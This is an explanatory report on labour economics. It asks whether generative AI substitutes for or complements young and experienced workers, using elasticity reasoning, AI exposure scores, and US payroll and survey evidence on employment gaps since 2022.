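# AI as a Substitute or a Complement for Workers: Entry-Level and Experienced Employment Since 2022

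## What does it mean for AI to be a substitute or a complement for a worker?

Since late 2022, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to generative AI (software that produces text, code and other material on request) has fallen relative to that of young workers in other occupations. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations have not seen a comparable relative decline in employment.

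The starting point is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the employment shortfall for US workers aged 22 to 25 at 19% by June 2026. Economists disagree about the reason. Firms may be giving AI the work they used to give to beginners, or AI may have made experience more valuable, or both. Much of the gap may also have little to do with AI, because interest rates, remote work and the end of a pandemic hiring boom changed the job market in the same years. Telling these explanations apart requires a more exact definition of what it means for AI to "replace" a worker.

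### Replacing a task and replacing a worker

AI is a *substitute* for a group of workers if cheaper or better AI lowers demand for them, meaning the number that employers want to hire at given wages, and a *complement* if it raises that demand. Better AI is in effect cheaper AI, since a system that does twice the work for the same fee costs half as much per unit of work. The definitions hold wages fixed because wages can also change. If firms want fewer juniors, junior pay may drop until firms hire some of them after all, and the number employed would then understate the fall in demand.

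Neither definition mentions tasks, which causes a lot of confusion. AI can take over a task without replacing workers if the firm's sales grow enough. Suppose a firm employs ten junior analysts who spend 40% of their hours cleaning data, and AI takes over all of the cleaning. If the firm sells as much analysis as before, it needs only six analysts to do the remaining work. If lower costs let it sell two-thirds more, it still needs ten, and if sales grow by more than that, it needs more than ten.

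AI can also help a worker in the everyday sense and still be a substitute in the economist's sense. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, point out that a tool may raise a junior's productivity while the firm responds by employing fewer juniors for the same output. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model this tension. In their model, AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do, speeds people up on the remaining tasks, and may let juniors do some work that seniors used to do. But the model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out the increase in output that brought the firm above back from six analysts to ten.

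### The elasticity formula

Labour economists have a standard formula that puts the growth of sales and the ease of swapping workers for machines side by side. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The elasticity of demand for workers of type $i$ with respect to the price of AI is

$$s(\sigma_i-\eta)$$

where $s$ is AI's share of costs and $\sigma_i$ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and that type of worker: how readily firms switch between the two when their relative price changes, at constant output. The last term, $\eta$, is the size of the elasticity of demand for the product, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the product's price falls by 1%. A positive result means that demand for the workers moves in the same direction as the price of AI, so cheaper AI lowers it and AI is a substitute. A negative result makes AI a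 complement. Since $s$ is always positive, the sign depends only on whether $\sigma_i$ is larger or smaller than $\eta$.

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derives the formula for two inputs, labour and capital, and Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, gives the same result in notes for a course at MIT. With AI in the place of capital and several types of worker, the reasoning goes like this:

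- The price of AI falls by 1%, so the cost of making one unit of the product falls by $s$%.
- Competition passes the saving on to customers. The product's price falls by $s$% and sales rise by $s\eta$%, which takes $s\eta$% more of every input, workers included. This is the scale effect.
- For any given amount of output, firms shift some work from people to AI, which cuts demand for workers of type $i$ by $s\sigma_i$%. This is the substitution effect.

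The net change is the scale effect minus the substitution effect.

The formula assumes that production has constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output), that competition keeps prices equal to costs, and that wages stay fixed as AI gets cheaper. If firms keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, the scale effect shrinks and AI is more of a substitute than the formula implies. The formula also applies to a firm or an industry that can expand. Output cannot grow in this way in a whole economy at full employment, so Hamermesh keeps only the substitution effect in that case. Finally, the formula describes small changes in the price of AI, since $s$ and $\sigma_i$ may change after a very large fall.

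Suppose AI makes up 5% of a firm's costs ($s=0.05$) and $\eta$ is 1. Juniors are easy to swap for AI, with $\sigma=3$, and seniors are hard to swap, with $\sigma=0.4$. The elasticity is then $0.05\times(3-1)=0.10$ for juniors and $0.05\times(0.4-1)=-0.03$ for seniors. A 10% fall in the price of AI therefore cuts demand for juniors by 1%, which makes AI a substitute for them, and raises demand for seniors by 0.3%, which makes it a complement to them.

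Now change only the demand for the product:

| Elasticity of product demand ($\eta$) | Change in demand for juniors | Change in demand for seniors | Seniors' lead over juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4% | −0.1% | 1.3 points |
| 1 | −1.0% | +0.3% | 1.3 points |
| 3.5 | +0.25% | +1.55% | 1.3 points |

AI is a substitute for both groups when customers barely respond to lower prices and a complement to both when they respond strongly, even though juniors are equally easy to replace in both cases. The gap between the groups, shown in the last column, stays the same because it depends on the difference between their $\sigma$ values and not on $\eta$. So even a well-measured gap between juniors and seniors cannot by itself establish that AI has lowered demand for juniors or raised demand for seniors. Establishing either one also requires knowing the absolute changes and having some idea of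 what they would have been without AI.

A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) uses a different model, in which AI workers compete with people for positions, and illustrates how much product demand can affect unemployment. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case. These results are model outputs and should not be read as forecasts.

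Economists also use these two words in slightly different senses. Hamermesh also classifies inputs by the substitution effect alone, holding output constant. If there are only two inputs, they must be substitutes in this sense. With more than two, $\sigma_i$ can be negative, so that cheaper AI raises demand for a type of worker even before sales grow. Another common convention is to call AI and labour substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, uses this convention. The convention agrees with the formula above when $\eta$ equals 1, but can give the wrong sign otherwise.

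### Four readings of the gap

The competing explanations of the puzzle differ in how $\sigma$ compares with $\eta$ for each group. The table shows the change that AI would cause in exposed occupations, relative to the same age group in less exposed ones.

| Reading | In the formula | Beginners: employment | Beginners: pay | Experienced: employment | Experienced: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution for beginners | $\sigma$ above $\eta$ for beginners, near $\eta$ for the experienced | Falls | Falls or holds | Little change | Little change |
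| Complementarity with experience | $\sigma$ near $\eta$ for beginners, below $\eta$ for the experienced | Little change | Little change | Rises | Rises or holds |
| Both at once | $\sigma$ above $\eta$ for beginners, below $\eta$ for the experienced | Falls | Falls or holds | Rises | Rises or holds |
| Neither | $s$ close to zero, or $\sigma$ near $\eta$ for both | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

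The usual argument for treating entry-level and experienced workers differently is that beginners have mostly codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and procedures, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge from years of practice.

The entries for pay are less definite than those for employment because the way a change in demand divides between jobs and wages depends on how easily workers can go elsewhere. If they can leave easily, employers have to keep paying the going rate and the change appears in headcount; otherwise, more of it appears in pay. Pay also does not distinguish the readings very well. The experience premium (the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay in the same occupation) would widen if AI displaced beginners, but also if it did not affect beginners and raised demand for experience.

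Employment has fallen among young workers and held steady among experienced ones, which at face value looks most like AI substituting for beginners. Complementarity with experience would not reduce young workers' employment on its own. It could produce the same pattern if combined with another force, such as a slump in exposed occupations that reduced demand for all workers while AI propped up demand for experienced ones. If AI is neither a substitute nor a complement, some other cause must have hit young workers in exposed occupations harder than their older colleagues.

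AI could also be a substitute for both entry-level and experienced workers, but a stronger one for entry-level workers. German managers' expectations roughly fit this pattern. Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 firms in mid-2026 and asked how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. Most managers expected no effect, but 31.3% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced employees, the shares were 24.9% and 10.1%. Before collecting the answers, Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase experienced hiring. The survey measures expectations rather than actual hiring, and large firms are overrepresented in the sample. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that if AI reduces entry-level hiring, it must increase experienced hiring.

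### How researchers score exposure

All of this talk of "exposed" occupations rests on a measurement, and much of the research on the gap uses the same one. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Their version of it had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For each task they asked whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality. There were three possible labels:

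- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2, exposure through further software: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of the model could.

Most later work uses a score called β, in which an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as one half and an E0 task as 0. An occupation's β is the weighted average across its tasks, where tasks that O\*NET lists as core get twice the weight of supplemental ones. For example, if an invented occupation has three core tasks labeled E1, E2 and E0 and two supplemental tasks labeled E1 and E0, the weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4. The weights add up to 8, so β is 4/8 = 0.5.

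People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both did the rating, and they chose the same label about two times in three. The average occupation scored 0.30 with human ratings and 0.34 with GPT-4's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues link the GPT-4 scores to payroll records and sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Hosseini and Lichtinger also use the GPT-4 scores. An error in those scores would affect all such studies, so their findings are a bit less independent than they look.

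The score's main limitation for this question, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. A high β means that AI could save a lot of time in an occupation. It does not show whether $\sigma$ is above or below $\eta$, so "exposed" does not mean "at risk". It also does not show that anyone in the occupation uses AI. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes theoretical exposure, which concerns what workers could be doing with AI, from usage data, which concern what they are doing.

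The score also poses a problem specific to comparisons by age, because it is assigned to occupations rather than individual workers. A 23-year-old software developer and a 50-year-old one have the same β even if the younger one writes routine code all day and the older one mostly decides what to build. The score therefore cannot show whether AI overlaps more with the work beginners do.

Exposure scores also depend on who rates the tasks and by what rule. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rules and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The disagreement was largest for supervisory roles and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, so it also changes the ranking of occupations, which is what employment studies mostly depend on. The half weight on E2 tasks is another judgment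 call. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a new index that counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index with E2 tasks at half weight, and more with E2 tasks at zero. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give to software that does not exist yet.

### How researchers compare groups over time

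Once occupations are ranked by exposure, researchers can check whether employment in the exposed ones changed after 2022. A change alone would not show much about AI's effect, because employment changes for many reasons. Most studies therefore use some form of *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose that between 2022 and 2026 employment of young workers goes from 100 to 95 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 105 in less exposed ones. The changes are −5 and +5, so the difference is −10. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

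The −10 is a relative figure, so it does not mean that AI destroyed ten jobs in every hundred. If beginners who fail to find work in an exposed occupation take jobs in a less exposed one, they lower employment in the first and raise it in the second, and the method counts them twice. A difference-in-differences comparison can also show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used this design on surveys of chatbot adoption in Denmark linked to administrative records, and found precisely estimated null effects on earnings and recorded hours.

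The calculation gives the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. A *pre-trend* is a divergence that began before the supposed cause. If young workers in exposed occupations had already been falling behind the others by two points a year, then eight of the ten points over four years would have been expected without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel paths in both sets of firms, but senior employment was already growing faster at the future adopters. Faster senior growth at adopters after 2022 is therefore weak evidence that AI raised demand for senior workers.

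Parallel paths before 2022 do not rule out a *confounder*, which is another cause that both affects employment and is correlated with AI exposure. A rise in interest rates cancels out of the comparison if it hurts all occupations equally, but it is a confounder if it hurts software firms most, because software work is also highly exposed to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal at Stanford's SIEPR, names rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work as the likely confounders. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

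Researchers commonly deal with confounders in two ways. They can add a control to compare occupations that are alike in some respect, such as how much remote work they allow. Or they can use a *triple difference*, which also compares two groups of workers, such as juniors and seniors, within each firm. This cancels out shocks that affect both groups equally, but not shocks that affect juniors more. Even an ordinary hiring freeze affects juniors more, because junior employment depends more on new hiring.

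Controls can remove part of the effect they are meant to isolate. The gap in the payroll data shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the education levels of occupations. Something other than AI may have affected graduate jobs after 2022. Or, as they note, education could be the channel through which AI affects jobs, if AI is best at the sort of knowledge people acquire in college.

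## What happened to young and experienced workers in US payroll records?

The 19% figure comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published results from these records in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision covers employment up to June 2026.

### The ADP records

The main sample is a *balanced panel*, meaning it contains only firms with payroll records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Otherwise employment would appear to rise or fall whenever a firm joined or left ADP. The sample covers full-time employees under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the number aged 22 to 25 at 250,000 to 350,000. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, reached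 at most 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to divide by both age and occupation without a lot of noise.

People move between age groups as they get older. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was no longer in the 22-to-25 group by June 2026. A fall in employment at ages 22 to 25 therefore means that firms employed fewer people of that age than before, not that the people who were in the group in 2022 lost their jobs.

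ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 standardized job titles to official occupation codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these codes to sort occupations into fifths by GPT-4 exposure score. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, construction laborers and home health aides, while the most exposed includes accountants, receptionists, software developers and customer service representatives. The fifths divide occupations rather than workers, so their shares of employment differ. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth held 38.3% of employment and the least exposed held 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a public website that updates the study's main results every month.

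Compared with the US economy, the sample has too many workers in manufacturing and wholesale, too few in retail, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has more workers in exposed occupations than the national surveys do. Employment in the panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in the official count of US payroll jobs, probably because the panel includes only firms that survived for five and a half years. The panel also excludes new firms, so if young people moved from established employers to startups, it would show only the jobs lost at the established employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar patterns by age and exposure when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that sample also contains few very small firms. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

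### Employment by age and exposure

The table shows how employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Workers | Occupations | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | All | about +6% |
| All ages | Most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| 22 to 25 | All | about −2% |
| 22 to 25 | Two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| 22 to 25 | Other three fifths | about +10% |
| 35 to 49 | Two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

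The first two rows show no sign of mass job loss. Exposed occupations grew, though a little more slowly than the rest. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the only group to shrink, while every older group grew, by as much as 11% at ages 35 to 40.

Employment declined among young workers in exposed occupations, a pattern that a general slump in youth employment would not explain. In the three less exposed fifths, employment grew by between 5% and 16% depending on the age group, with no clear order by age, and the 10% growth for young workers was in the middle of that range. Workers aged 35 to 49 did well even in the exposed occupations.

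The decline was also fairly broad. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth, compared with about 30% in the most exposed fifth. Their employment in the most exposed fifth fell in all four regions of the country, by about 7% in the South, 9% in the Midwest, 13% in the Northeast and 21% in the West. On the dashboard, software developers and customer service representatives, two very different occupations, both show large or noticeable losses among the youngest workers and growth among those past their mid-thirties. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, who are in the second least exposed fifth. Employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest workers.

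A decline of this size barely affects total employment because the group is small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022. A bit more than half of them, or about 4% of the whole sample, worked in the two most exposed fifths. An 11% decline in that group reduces total employment by less than half a percent.

### The arithmetic of the 19% gap

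The headline figure takes only one division. Set employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in November 2022 to 1 in both groups of occupations. By June 2026 it stood at 0.89 in the two most exposed fifths and at 1.10 in the other three:

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10}=0.81$$

Employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11% while employment in the others grew. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. The difference between the two growth rates is 21 percentage points, which is why people cite both 19% and 21 points.

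Young people's total employment fell only 2%, despite a 19% shortfall in the occupations that held more than half of their jobs, because growth in other occupations offset most of the losses. For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, employment had fallen to 50.7 in the exposed occupations and risen to 47.3 in the others, for a total of 98.

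In this example, if the exposed occupations had "kept pace" and also grown by 10%, there would be 110 young workers in total instead of 98. That benchmark may be too high, since it counts twice anyone who took a less exposed job because they couldn't find an exposed one. In the extreme case, the total would have been 98 anyway and only the split changed. The exposed occupations would then have had 57% of 98, or 55.9 workers, and the actual 50.7 would be a shortfall of 9%. The payroll data do not show how much of this reallocation took place.

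### Estimates for each age group

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a regression for each age group, with one observation per occupation. The outcome is the percentage change in the age group's employment in that occupation between November 2022 and June 2026:

$$g_o=a+b_2Q_{2o}+b_3Q_{3o}+b_4Q_{4o}+b_5Q_{5o}+e_o$$

Here $g_o$ is the growth in occupation $o$, and $Q_{5o}$ is 1 if the occupation is in the most exposed fifth and 0 otherwise. The other $Q$ terms are defined the same way. The least exposed fifth has no term, so $a$ is its average growth, and each $b$ is the difference between another fifth's average growth and $a$. The term $e_o$ is the difference between the occupation's growth and the average for its fifth. Occupations with more workers get more weight, so a tiny occupation that doubles in size has little effect on the result.

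For ages 22 to 25, $b_5$ is −0.179, so employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. The standard error of 0.036 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −25 to −11 points. These estimates use a smaller panel of firms with records back to January 2018, so they cover more of the years before ChatGPT. The last column repeats the estimation for firms with records since 2021. All figures are in percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth and are estimated without controls, with standard errors in parentheses.

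| Age | Fourth fifth (firms since 2018) | Most exposed fifth (firms since 2018) | Most exposed fifth (firms since 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 (4.1) | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| 26–30 | −6.4 (3.2) | −4.8 (3.3) | −7.4 (2.8) |
| 31–34 | −4.5 (2.8) | −1.4 (3.0) | −3.0 (2.8) |
| 35–40 | +0.3 (2.6) | +0.1 (3.1) | −3.2 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +6.5 (3.0) | +3.1 (3.2) | +1.7 (2.4) |
| 50+ | +1.5 (2.7) | −0.9 (2.9) | −1.7 (2.3) |

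The gap shrinks quickly with age. There is some evidence of a smaller gap in the late twenties, and from age 35 up the estimates for the most exposed fifth are close to zero. The standard error is about 3 points, however, so a gap of 5 or 6 points at ages 35 to 40 would still fit the data. It is fair to say that experienced workers had no comparable gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that there was no effect.

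For the youngest group, employment growth drops between the third and fourth fifths of exposure rather than declining steadily as exposure rises. Employment in the second fifth grew 3.9 points more than in the least exposed fifth, and employment in the third grew 1.3 points less, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The drop comes roughly where the occupations change from nurses, drivers and shop assistants to managers, financial analysts and lawyers, so any other cause that was bad for young people in office jobs would produce a similar drop.

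The regression result and the headline figure are close in size but measure different things. The 19% is a ratio comparing the two most exposed fifths with the other three, while the 17.9 points are the difference in growth rates between the most and least exposed fifths.

### Hiring and departures

Employment in a group can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. An occupation with 100 young workers might have 30 leave and 30 join every year. If firms lay off ten more people than usual, 40 leave and 30 join. If they hire ten fewer, 30 leave and 20 join. Employment falls to 90 either way, but in the second case layoffs do not rise, and the people harmed are those who were looking for a first job and did not get one.

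Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. Separations include both quits and dismissals. The researchers total hires and separations separately over twelve months and divide each total by the group's employment at the start of that period.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, for all age groups and at all levels of AI exposure. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed. If AI were pushing young employees out of their jobs, separations in exposed occupations should have risen relative to the others. The employment gap among young workers comes from hiring, which fell more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed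 after 2022. The drop in separations would by itself have kept employment up in exposed occupations, so hiring must have fallen by more than one would infer from employment alone.

Employment in an age band can also change without hires or separations, when workers have birthdays or move to an occupation in a different fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both flows, and neither changed enough to explain the gap.

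AI could explain the hiring gap, but so could many other causes, because employers who want to shrink usually stop hiring before they start dismissing people, whatever their reason. Among young workers, a general hiring slowdown might even hit those in exposed occupations hardest, because these occupations tend to require a college degree and more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that a similar divergence appears in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the typical age of entry differs less between exposed and other jobs. This response is reasonable, though the 18-to-21 group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

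Departures may also matter more in some places than in the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues, who used California unemployment insurance claims and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The study's headline number has risen with each version, by half over a year. Part of that rise comes from a change in the measure, so the gap itself has grown by less than half.

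In the first version, with data to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations. In November 2025, with data to September, they raised this to 16%. Both figures came from a regression that compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations inside the same firm in the same month, so cuts that a firm makes across the board drop out. (The underlying estimates were about 12 and 15 log points, a logarithmic scale close to percentages. Declines of that size are strictly 11% and 14%, and the published figures are roughly what comes from dividing by the lower number instead of the higher one.)

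The 19% gap is not adjusted for firms. By the same unadjusted measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. That is about a third of a point a month, compared with almost half a point a month between November 2022 and July 2025. The gap has kept widening, but there is no sign that it is widening faster.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched because the new measure requires no modeling choices. They also report that the firm-adjusted estimates have become less stable. For the 2026 revision, they improved the matching between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure scores and began filling in occupations, which had been missing for about 30% of the sample. The table shows how these changes affected the within-firm estimates for ages 22 to 25. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true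 difference were zero.

| Data and choice of firms | Fourth fifth (log points) | Most exposed fifth (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, larger firms only | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, same rule | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| August 2026 version, nearly all usable firms | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

The estimate for the second-most exposed fifth of occupations held up. The estimate for the most exposed fifth, previously the headline result, fell by more than half under the original rule and is no longer statistically significant. It is also much smaller than the unadjusted gap of 18 or 19 points between that fifth and the one it is compared with. The samples differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that part of the unadjusted gap comes from differences between firms. Young people in exposed occupations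 may have worked disproportionately for employers where employment was growing slowly for all workers. The new headline measure is easier to understand and reproduce, but it includes those differences between firms.

Filling in missing occupations also makes the decline look steeper. With the new method, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth was 12% below its November 2022 level in June 2026, compared with 8% below without any filling in. The November 2025 version reported a 6% decline in the most exposed occupations by September 2025. The 8% decline is the closest comparison with that figure because the earlier versions left out workers with no recorded job title.

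Much of the difference probably comes from the method for filling in missing occupations. If a worker's occupation is missing and no earlier record lists it, the method uses the next record that does. This can add workers to the November 2022 count but not to the June 2026 count, because the data end there, so growth looks weaker than it was. Because this method applies to every occupation, it should distort the size of the decline more than the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs.

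Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call the facts in their 2026 revision "early, descriptive indicators" and caution that these are not estimates of AI's causal effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, they add that the instability of the firm-adjusted estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap is due to AI and how far the ADP results apply to the wider economy. According to the dashboard notes, the declines before 2024 were largely due to causes other than AI.

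### The months since June 2026

The dashboard continues the series with a slightly different sample. It uses firms with five years of continuous records, about 25,000 at launch. The five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes a little with every update, and small month-to-month changes in the series may not mean much.

Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly bulletin from ADP's research arm, that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. The decline was 3% in July, the 34th straight month of contraction by Richardson's count. In the least exposed jobs, employment for this age group was flat over the year in both months. Among 26-to-30-year-olds, July employment was down 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed jobs. This fits the regression evidence that the gap may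 reach into the late twenties.

The dashboard's update of 21 October 2026 describes the declines among young workers in exposed occupations as still deepening and mentions "muted evidence" of similar patterns up to age 34. It also breaks the figures down by sex:

| Ages 22 to 25 | Yearly change since November 2022 | Change over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
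| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Among young women and men, employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI has been falling faster over the past year than before. Employment has also weakened in the least exposed fifth, where generative AI can do very little of the work, and among women it has gone from growth to a clear decline. As a result, the difference in growth between the two fifths narrowed from 5.8 to 1.8 percentage points a year for women and from 5.2 to 4.2 points for men.

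## Do official statistics and other countries show the same pattern?

Government data cover employers of all kinds, while ADP's clients are not a random sample of US employers. But no official US source is as large and timely as ADP's data and also records each worker's age and occupation, so each source can check only part of the result.

### US unemployment insurance records

The fullest official source is the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count jobs, hires and departures by age, industry and state. The Census Bureau compiles them from unemployment insurance filings by nearly all private employers. Tucker (2026), an economist at the Bureau, uses them in *You're (not) Hired* to study workers aged 22 to 24.

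The tables do not include occupations, so Tucker sorts combinations of industry and state, such as accounting firms in Ohio, into fifths by AI exposure. An auditor, a receptionist and a janitor at the same accounting firm count as equally exposed, which dilutes any effect specific to an occupation. If half of an industry's young staff work in exposed occupations and their employment falls by 20%, while the other half's holds steady, the industry shows a fall of 10%. The comparison also includes the effects of anything else that happened to the industry, such as a slump in demand for its services. So there is no simple way to convert Tucker's figure into one comparable with ADP's 19%.

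In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, regression-adjusted employment of young workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the decline came from hiring, which dropped immediately and stayed low.

The hiring *rate* had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. Suppose an industry with 100 young workers cuts its hiring of young people from 40 a year to 32. Its hiring rate falls from 40% to 32%. Once it has only 80 young workers, the same 32 hires bring the rate back to 40%, though it still hires eight fewer young people a year than before.

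The filings include new firms, so young workers moving from established employers to startups in the same industry cannot explain Tucker's result, though such moves might explain the result in the ADP panel. Tucker also finds that higher exposure goes with fewer young workers and fewer hires across most sectors, even though the most exposed fifth comes mostly from a handful of them.

Tucker also compares young workers with older ones in the same industries and finds that job gains and replacement hires (hires that fill a leaver's place) dropped abruptly for young workers, relative to older ones, when ChatGPT came out. But there is some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative employment decline to monetary policy. Young workers' earnings growth slowed only slightly more in the most exposed industries than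 in the others.

### The Current Population Survey

The Current Population Survey does record occupations, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on its small sample, the results were very noisy.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 analysis by Atkinson and Yamco for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reduces the noise by dividing occupations into three groups instead of five and averaging over twelve months. The share of 20-to-24-year-olds working in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5%. Employment rose or held roughly steady in the other groups examined, including workers aged 25 to 55 in the same occupations.

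The survey interviews the same people in several months, so it also shows that the decline occurred among people entering the labor force, such as recent graduates. The rate at which young entrants find work in an exposed occupation in the first month has fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023. The equivalent rate for the least exposed occupations has held steady since ChatGPT's release. Young workers already in exposed occupations did not become unemployed more often than before, and unemployed young people who had last worked in those occupations found jobs at about the same rate as other unemployed people.

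This evidence, from a household survey independent of ADP, supports the finding in the payroll data that the gap comes from hiring. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if all of the lost employment had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

### The American Community Survey

The American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau, is a better check on the size of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to compare the youngest workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. They averaged ADP's monthly figures to get a comparable annual change. The table shows how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

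| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |

Across the whole economy, the gap in the ADP data is six times as large as the gap in the survey and lies well outside the survey's confidence interval. The survey gap is not clearly different from zero.

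The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, the white-collar industries where one would most expect to see an effect of AI. This gives the ADP study some support, but the survey estimate is imprecise, and its interval also includes gaps of 10 and 30 points.

Most of the disagreement between the survey and ADP comes from education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while ADP shows it growing modestly slower.

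The survey's inclusion of workers such as part-timers and the self-employed makes little difference. Restricting it to full-time civilian employees changes the overall gap from −2.2 to −1.9 points.

A change in the survey's weights explains more. A respondent's weight is the number of people they stand for, and the Census Bureau sets the weights so that the totals match its population estimates. It revised those estimates substantially for 2024, mainly because it had a better method of estimating net immigration. Suppose the survey reached 100 cleaners in both years, who stood for 10,000 cleaners in 2022 and 11,000 in 2024. Employment of cleaners would appear to have grown by 10% even if only the weights had changed. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages with earlier years where possible, rather than totals, but employment growth is a change in totals.

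As a rough check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weighting them. This doubled the overall gap to −4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's. In education, health and public administration, the gap in favor of exposed occupations shrank by 13 points, to about 11. However, unweighted counts also change when some groups become more or less likely to answer the survey.

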